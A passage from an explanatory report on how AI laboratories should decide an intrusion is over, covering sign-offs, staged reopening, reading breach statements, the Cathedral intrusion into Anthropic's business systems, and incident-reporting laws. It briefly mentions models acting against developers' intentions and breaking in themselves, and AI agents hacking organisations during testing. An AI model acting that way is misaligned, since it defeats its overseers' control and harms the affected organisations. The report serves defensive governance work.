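A better arrangement is for the research lead to state what harm waiting would do, the security lead to state what remains unknown, and an executive responsible for both to decide and sign. If one of the four signatures is missing, the executive can still reopen a system while it is monitored, but has to record the reason and the risk under their own name. They should not be able to declare the incident closed. At a small company where one person would otherwise sign everything, an outside firm can check the claims.

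Official guidance also suggests a role for senior managers. NIST notes that an organisation's leaders may hold authority over drastic steps, such as shutting down or rebuilding critical services, and recommends a written policy on who may disconnect systems. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices advise developers to start or resume training and evaluations only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

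In July, OpenAI had not fully settled when an incident may be declared closed. It resumed its cyber evaluations that month, shortly before its agents reached the internet again. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI promised to clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve restoration. It also plans to define which warning signs staff must escalate, based on their severity.

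OpenAI wrote the plan for misalignment incidents, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, not for stolen credentials. OpenAI also did not say who would make the final decision on restoration. The same rules would still be useful after a phishing attack, because the people who need the cluster would put the same pressure on whoever decides.

Reopening an incident should be much easier than closing it. Any responder on shift should be able to restrict a system again without asking permission. A false alarm wastes a few hours of work, but waiting overnight for an executive's approval could give the attacker time to copy a model.

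### The cost of strict criteria

Strict criteria for closing an incident can halt research for weeks. For example, a cluster of 10,000 processors that cost $2 an hour each would cost $480,000 for every idle day, or $14.4 million for a 30-day quiet period. To avoid that cost, a laboratory may lower its criteria, or its staff may hesitate to declare an incident.

The laboratory can avoid most of this cost by reopening its systems in stages. Ruth's laboratory stopped its cluster for about 74 hours, which costs about $1.5 million at these prices, and repeating the lost training adds roughly $550,000. Email and chat can return first, then each code repository once reviewers finish with it, as Grafana did in May. The cluster follows, with its outside connections restricted until the incident is closed.

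Closing an incident in stages also makes long periods of monitoring practical, because research can continue in the meantime. After an intrusion by a spy, a month without suspicious activity is weak evidence that the spy has gone, and the laboratory may have to monitor its systems for a year or more.

Reopening in stages carries a risk that attackers will return to cleaned systems from unchecked ones. CISA warns that attackers often have several ways in and can return if the eradication was poorly coordinated. A reopened system therefore must not accept credentials from an unchecked one, which is hard to arrange at a laboratory where a single login opens everything. Restrictions can also stay in place after they are needed, or lapse without anyone noticing. NIST's guide suggests considering how long each containment measure should last, from an emergency fix that staff must remove within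 hours to a permanent change. A laboratory can do the same when reopening by giving each restriction an owner and a review date.

The other objection is that criteria encourage box-ticking. CISA's checklist has columns for the action taken and the date completed, and one item is to reset the passwords on compromised accounts. An agency could truthfully mark that item complete while an attacker was still using a stolen session. CISA has some protection against this because it can ask for the logs before it closes a case, but a company that reviews its own checklist does not.

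Closure criteria are harder to tick off without checking if they require a test that could fail. In Ruth's case, a box marked "all keys revoked" would have been wrong on Thursday, and the laboratory learned this only because someone tried the keys. A tired engineer might still copy out the previous week's results instead of running the test. The laboratory can guard against this by secretly adding a working dummy credential to the list. If the engineer reports that every service refused every credential, the test has to be done again, because the dummy should have been accepted.

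## Who outside the laboratory can check its account?

When Ruth's laboratory closes its incident, almost everyone outside it has to take its word that the attacker is gone. Customers and suppliers can't read its logs. They get a public statement a few paragraphs long, often edited by lawyers, and have to judge from its wording how much the laboratory knows.

### Reading a public statement

A company that reports "no evidence of access" may have searched a complete log or had no log to search. The report is evidence that no access occurred only if the company searched a log that was running at the time and would have recorded the access.

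Suppose investigators initially estimate a 20% chance that an intruder read a checkpoint, then find no trace of a read. If the log would have captured 95% of such reads, the chance falls to about 1%. If it would have captured half, the chance falls to about 11%, and if the log was switched off, the chance stays at 20%. In all three cases, the laboratory could publish the same statement that it found no trace of a read.

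A company can also honestly report that it found no intrusion and be wrong. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that two of the three victims told Anthropic they had not previously detected the activity. Until Anthropic contacted them, both could have truthfully said they had no evidence of an intrusion.

| Wording | What it means | What a reader still needs |
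|---|---|---|
| "We aren't aware of any misuse" | The company knows of none, but may not have looked | Whether anyone searched |
| "We found no evidence of misuse" | Someone looked and found nothing | Which records they searched, and whether misuse would have appeared there |
| "Based on our investigation to date" | The finding may change | The date, and a later update |
| "The weights were not accessed" | A flat claim about what happened | A complete log of reads for the whole intrusion |

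Anthropic used two of these hedges in January 2024, after a contractor sent a file of customers' names and account balances to an outsider. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic confirms it suffered a data leak*, the company called the error isolated "based on our investigation to date" and said it wasn't aware of any resulting malicious behaviour. Such hedges are honest in the first days of an investigation, when a firmer claim would be a guess. Fireworks AI, for example, had to revise its first "no evidence" statement a month later.

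To judge any of these phrases, a reader needs to know:

- which dates the search covered, since a search that starts on the day of the phishing email can't rule out an earlier intruder
- which logs the company held for those dates, and where they had gaps
- which systems it searched and which it left out
- who did the searching, and whether they had also done the clean-up

Ruth's laboratory could fit all of this into a short paragraph:

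> We searched login records and network measurements for the training cluster from a month before the theft until the day we closed the incident. One shared disk kept no record of reads during the intrusion, so we are treating the checkpoint on it as read. We did not search employees' personal computers. A team that took no part in the clean-up did the search.

An attacker would learn little from this, because the laboratory has since given the disk a read log.

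### Anthropic and Cathedral

In early October 2026 a US security startup called Cathedral, working within Anthropic's bug bounty programme, told Anthropic that it had got into the company's internal systems. According to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report, Cathedral's researchers spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then turned to business programs that Anthropic buys from other companies, and their AI agents found a way in within 12 hours. Cathedral said it reached meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages in which staff discussed advanced models.

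Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code or model weights. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* quotes Anthropic as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us," and "We shut off their access the same day." Anthropic also told federal officials about the incident, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*.

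Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Both companies had a commercial interest in how the incident was reported. Cathedral sells security services to the US government, and Independent en Español's *Startup de inteligencia artificial logra hackear a Anthropic* notes that the news appeared hours after Anthropic filed to go public.

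Both sides agree that Cathedral used suppliers' software to enter some of Anthropic's business systems, so an outsider can accept that much. There is also some reason to believe Anthropic about the weights. Cathedral would have gained a great deal of attention by reaching them, but it doesn't claim to have done so in the published accounts.

Other parts of Anthropic's account are harder to assess. "The same day" could mean the day the monitoring raised its alert or the day Cathedral reported its findings. If it was the second, Cathedral may have kept its access for some time after the alert. Anthropic said its monitoring flagged "some" of the activity but did not say how much. If Cathedral left things out of its report, Anthropic had to find them in its own logs, and nobody outside the company knows how complete those logs are.

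Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*. To check this claim, an outsider would need to know how long the flaws had existed and how far back Anthropic and its suppliers could search. Neither side has named the suppliers, for security reasons. Playtech's *Agenții AI ai unui startup asociat lui Elon Musk ar fi spart* concludes that the published material is too limited for anyone to establish the full extent of the incident independently.

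Anthropic took the affected services offline and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had fixed the flaws. That was a sensible condition, but the suppliers' confirmation doesn't show whether somebody had already used the flaws to get in and add an account. Darin Fredde of Ridge Security, a company that sells security testing, told TechRadar that the real measure was "independent verification that those attack paths are closed".

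Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI company Cognition, studied Cathedral's findings, called them serious and thought they showed a weakness in how Anthropic manages outside software. This is the closest thing to a public second opinion, but it is a review of Cathedral's findings, which can't show what Anthropic's monitoring recorded.

An examiner with both companies' logs could settle much of the dispute. By matching each of Cathedral's actions to Anthropic's alerts, they could find out what Cathedral had left out and what share of its activity Anthropic had noticed. That share would give Anthropic its real detection rate, which laboratories normally have to stage test intrusions to measure.

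Even a proven claim about weights and code would not cover the ideas in the Slack messages. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, an Anthropic developer who resigned in September had publicly criticised the company for discussing critical work on ordinary office messaging tools.

Outsiders have had similar trouble checking a laboratory's account of an attack on other people. Anthropic published a detailed narrative of a hacking campaign that used its AI, but The Express Tribune pointed out in January 2026 that the company had not released the technical data needed to confirm its findings.

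### What a hired investigator adds

A laboratory that wants people to believe its account often hires a forensic firm, whose staff examine disks, memory and logs. They may recognise an attacker's tools from another victim's network, which the laboratory's own engineers have never seen. They also didn't design the systems or carry out the clean-up, so they have less reason to defend either. Grafana Labs published both its own summary of its breach and Mandiant's finding, so readers could see that the summary went further than the finding.

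However, the client pays the firm, which may hope to be hired again. The client also supplies the logs and decides which systems the firm examines. If the firm finds nothing in three systems, that finding doesn't cover a fourth that it wasn't asked to search.

In the United States, a breached company's law firm often hires the investigators. If customers sue, the company can then argue that the findings are confidential because they were prepared for its legal defence. Courts don't always accept this. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach, partly because Mandiant had already been working for the bank under an earlier contract. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people in the industry for a 2023 law-review article and found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write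 a report. So when a company announces that an outside firm has investigated, there may be no written report to check.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines an "independent external" party as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from its control in reaching conclusions. The definition was written for other kinds of outside reviewer, but it is a useful test here. A firm that earns much of its income from one laboratory would fail it, as would a firm whose contract lets the client rewrite its findings.

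Government investigators have more freedom, because the company doesn't choose or pay them. The US Cyber Safety Review Board examined a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese spies used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read officials' email. In September 2023, Microsoft published what it believed was the likely explanation for the theft of the key. It told the board in November that the post was inaccurate, but didn't tell customers until March 2024, when it corrected the post after repeated questions from the board. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025.

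A laboratory that hires a firm to investigate can still make the investigation more convincing by publishing the firm's conclusions verbatim, along with a list of the systems its investigators examined and the name of whoever hired the firm.

### The legal duties in December 2026

Reporting laws could get the evidence to someone with the power to ask questions, but none of the rules below normally requires a report for a stolen login alone.

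| Rule | Is a stolen login enough? | Unauthorised access to weights | Deadline | When is the incident over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | Reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not defined |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | No | Same as California | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened; 24 hours for an imminent risk | Not defined |
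| EU code of practice, for companies that sign it | No, unless it leads to a serious breach involving a model | Counts as exfiltration | 5 days, then updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution | When the company has taken steps to repair the harm and reduce the related risks |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA), once its final rule takes effect | Usually not | No separate rule | 72 hours after reasonable belief | When the company tells CISA that it has fully resolved the incident |
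| US securities rules, for public companies | Only if it matters to investors | Only if it matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | Not defined |

The most surprising gap is in the two state laws, which apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California law, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. Both count unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights only if the access "results in death or bodily injury". A spy who copied a laboratory's best model and used it quietly would not trigger a report under that clause in either state.

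Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that a theft of weights should be reported before anyone has been hurt. They give three reasons for reporting some events early: there may be little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm may be likely if nobody acts, and the developer can't see what happens outside its own systems. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

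A law with an earlier trigger could require a report only when a developer has good reason to believe that an outsider read or copied the weights of a frontier model. This would mostly address the main objection to an earlier trigger, which is that regulators could receive a report about every unexplained file read. It should produce few reports, because the public record contains no confirmed theft of a leading laboratory's closed model. Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria on ten incidents, none of which was a theft of weights, so their case here rests on the reasoning and the comparison with disease.

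Officials would also learn little from a report under the state laws about whether the attacker was gone. The reporting forms must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. In New York, a 24-hour warning to the police or another authority doesn't replace the 72-hour report to the state, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains.

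Another part of both laws may matter more after a break-in. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. A large developer that knew its protections had failed but announced that they had worked could therefore break the law even if the theft was not reportable. New York's penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Its attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

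The EU code comes closer to what a defender needs. It is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its definition of exfiltration covers "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage by an unauthorised actor, so an intruder who only opened the files could count. Companies must report such a breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that their model was involved. The report must include the incident's start and end dates and the chain of events, and the company must record what it doesn't yet know.

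Where the code and the Act define the same term differently, the Act's definition applies. Gomez and colleagues read the Act's definition of a "serious incident" as requiring some harm in nearly every case, so a company whose weights had been copied, with no visible damage yet, might argue that it had nothing to report. The code explicitly mentions weights, which is a good reason to reject that argument, but the wording doesn't rule it out.

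The code's definition of "resolved" is also a weak test of whether attackers are gone. It requires a company to have adopted measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A company could do that in good faith while an attacker still held a key the company had overlooked.

CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, better defines when an incident is over. A company must keep sending CISA important new information until it tells the agency that the incident has concluded and been fully mitigated and resolved. In its 2024 proposal for the detailed rule, CISA suggested that this point comes when the company has finished investigating and dealt with the root cause, which includes removing unauthorised access. That is close to the closure test for Ruth's laboratory, though the company judges for itself whether it has passed.

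CISA's proposed rule would require reports of a substantial loss of confidentiality and of some break-ins through a cloud provider or another supplier. It would probably cover large AI laboratories. But the duty to report doesn't begin until a final rule takes effect, and CISA postponed that rule from October 2025 to May 2026.

Under rules the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023 to inform investors, a public company must describe a cybersecurity incident if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company can leave out technical details that would hamper its response, and it can delay the report if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a serious risk to national security or public safety. In January 2024, Microsoft reported the Midnight Blizzard break-in under these rules, and it filed an amendment in March when it knew more. A privately owned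 laboratory has no such duty. Anthropic will have this duty when it becomes a public company, and until then its share prospectus must not mislead investors.

Ruth's laboratory would not have to report the incident to California, because nobody was hurt. If it had signed the EU code, it would be wise to report by Sunday, five days after Ruth's call, since the attacker could have read a checkpoint on the shared disk. Its first update would then be due the day before it closed the incident. If CIRCIA's rule was in force and covered the laboratory, CISA would probably expect a report by Friday morning. Laws on personal data might add deadlines, depending on what was in Ruth's mail.

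### The auditors due by 31 December

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in the White House accord of September 2026 to bring in outside auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House said on 3 December that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month. The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who would presumably check them.

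The auditor's remit under the accord doesn't mention closing an incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes controls on what models can do and on break-ins by the models themselves. Under the accord, the auditor must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An auditor could read that broadly and check whether the laboratory would notice an intruder on its training cluster, but nothing requires them to test whether a revoked key still works after a phishing attack.

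The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it morally binding. It doesn't name a common auditor or set a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could pass different examinations. The auditors report to a committee of each company's board, and the accord doesn't commit anyone to publishing the findings. A laboratory could still add incident closure to its auditor's contract. The auditor could then repeat the credential tests, check that the important logs were on, and sign off alongside the team that did the work.

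Two state programmes will add outside review in 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Illinois will require independent audits of developers' compliance with its own AI safety law. A new $55 million centre at Binghamton University will help New York review companies' safety frameworks. An auditor who checks a framework may find that the laboratory keeps no read logs, which is much more useful to learn before a theft than after. Neither programme has a stated role in deciding whether a particular attacker is gone.

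### Confidential or public?

Reports to California and New York are exempt from the states' public-records laws, for good reasons. An honest report might name a system with no logs or a supplier with an unfixed flaw, and an attacker could use either. A company is also likely to report earlier, and admit more uncertainty, if customers and lawyers won't read its initial report. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* casts doubt on whether that will hold in practice.

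A regulator that receives many reports can also spot links that no single victim would see. An agency with the logs of all the AI platforms that reported break-ins in the autumn of 2026 might have established whether they shared a supplier. Under the present state definitions, though, few reports of those break-ins would have reached an agency.

A confidential report doesn't help the people who need to act. Notion, for instance, cut off Fireworks only after hearing of its breach. Publication also lets outside researchers find mistakes, as they did when they worked out which of Trivy's tokens Aqua Security had replaced.

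The public summaries planned by California and New York won't let outsiders check a laboratory's account, because the figures will be anonymised and combined. California will publish its summaries every year from January 2027, and New York from January 2028. The first ones may contain almost nothing, because few companies meet the definition of a frontier developer and few thefts meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

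The arguments for secrecy are strongest in the first weeks, while flaws are open and the attacker may be watching, and much weaker after closure, when the laboratory has fixed the flaws and revoked the credentials. A sensible rule would require an early confidential report with the technical detail, immediate warnings to anyone whose credentials or data are at risk, and a public account soon after closure. The public account could leave out network addresses and the names of security tools, but it should name the investigators and list the dates, logs and systems they searched.
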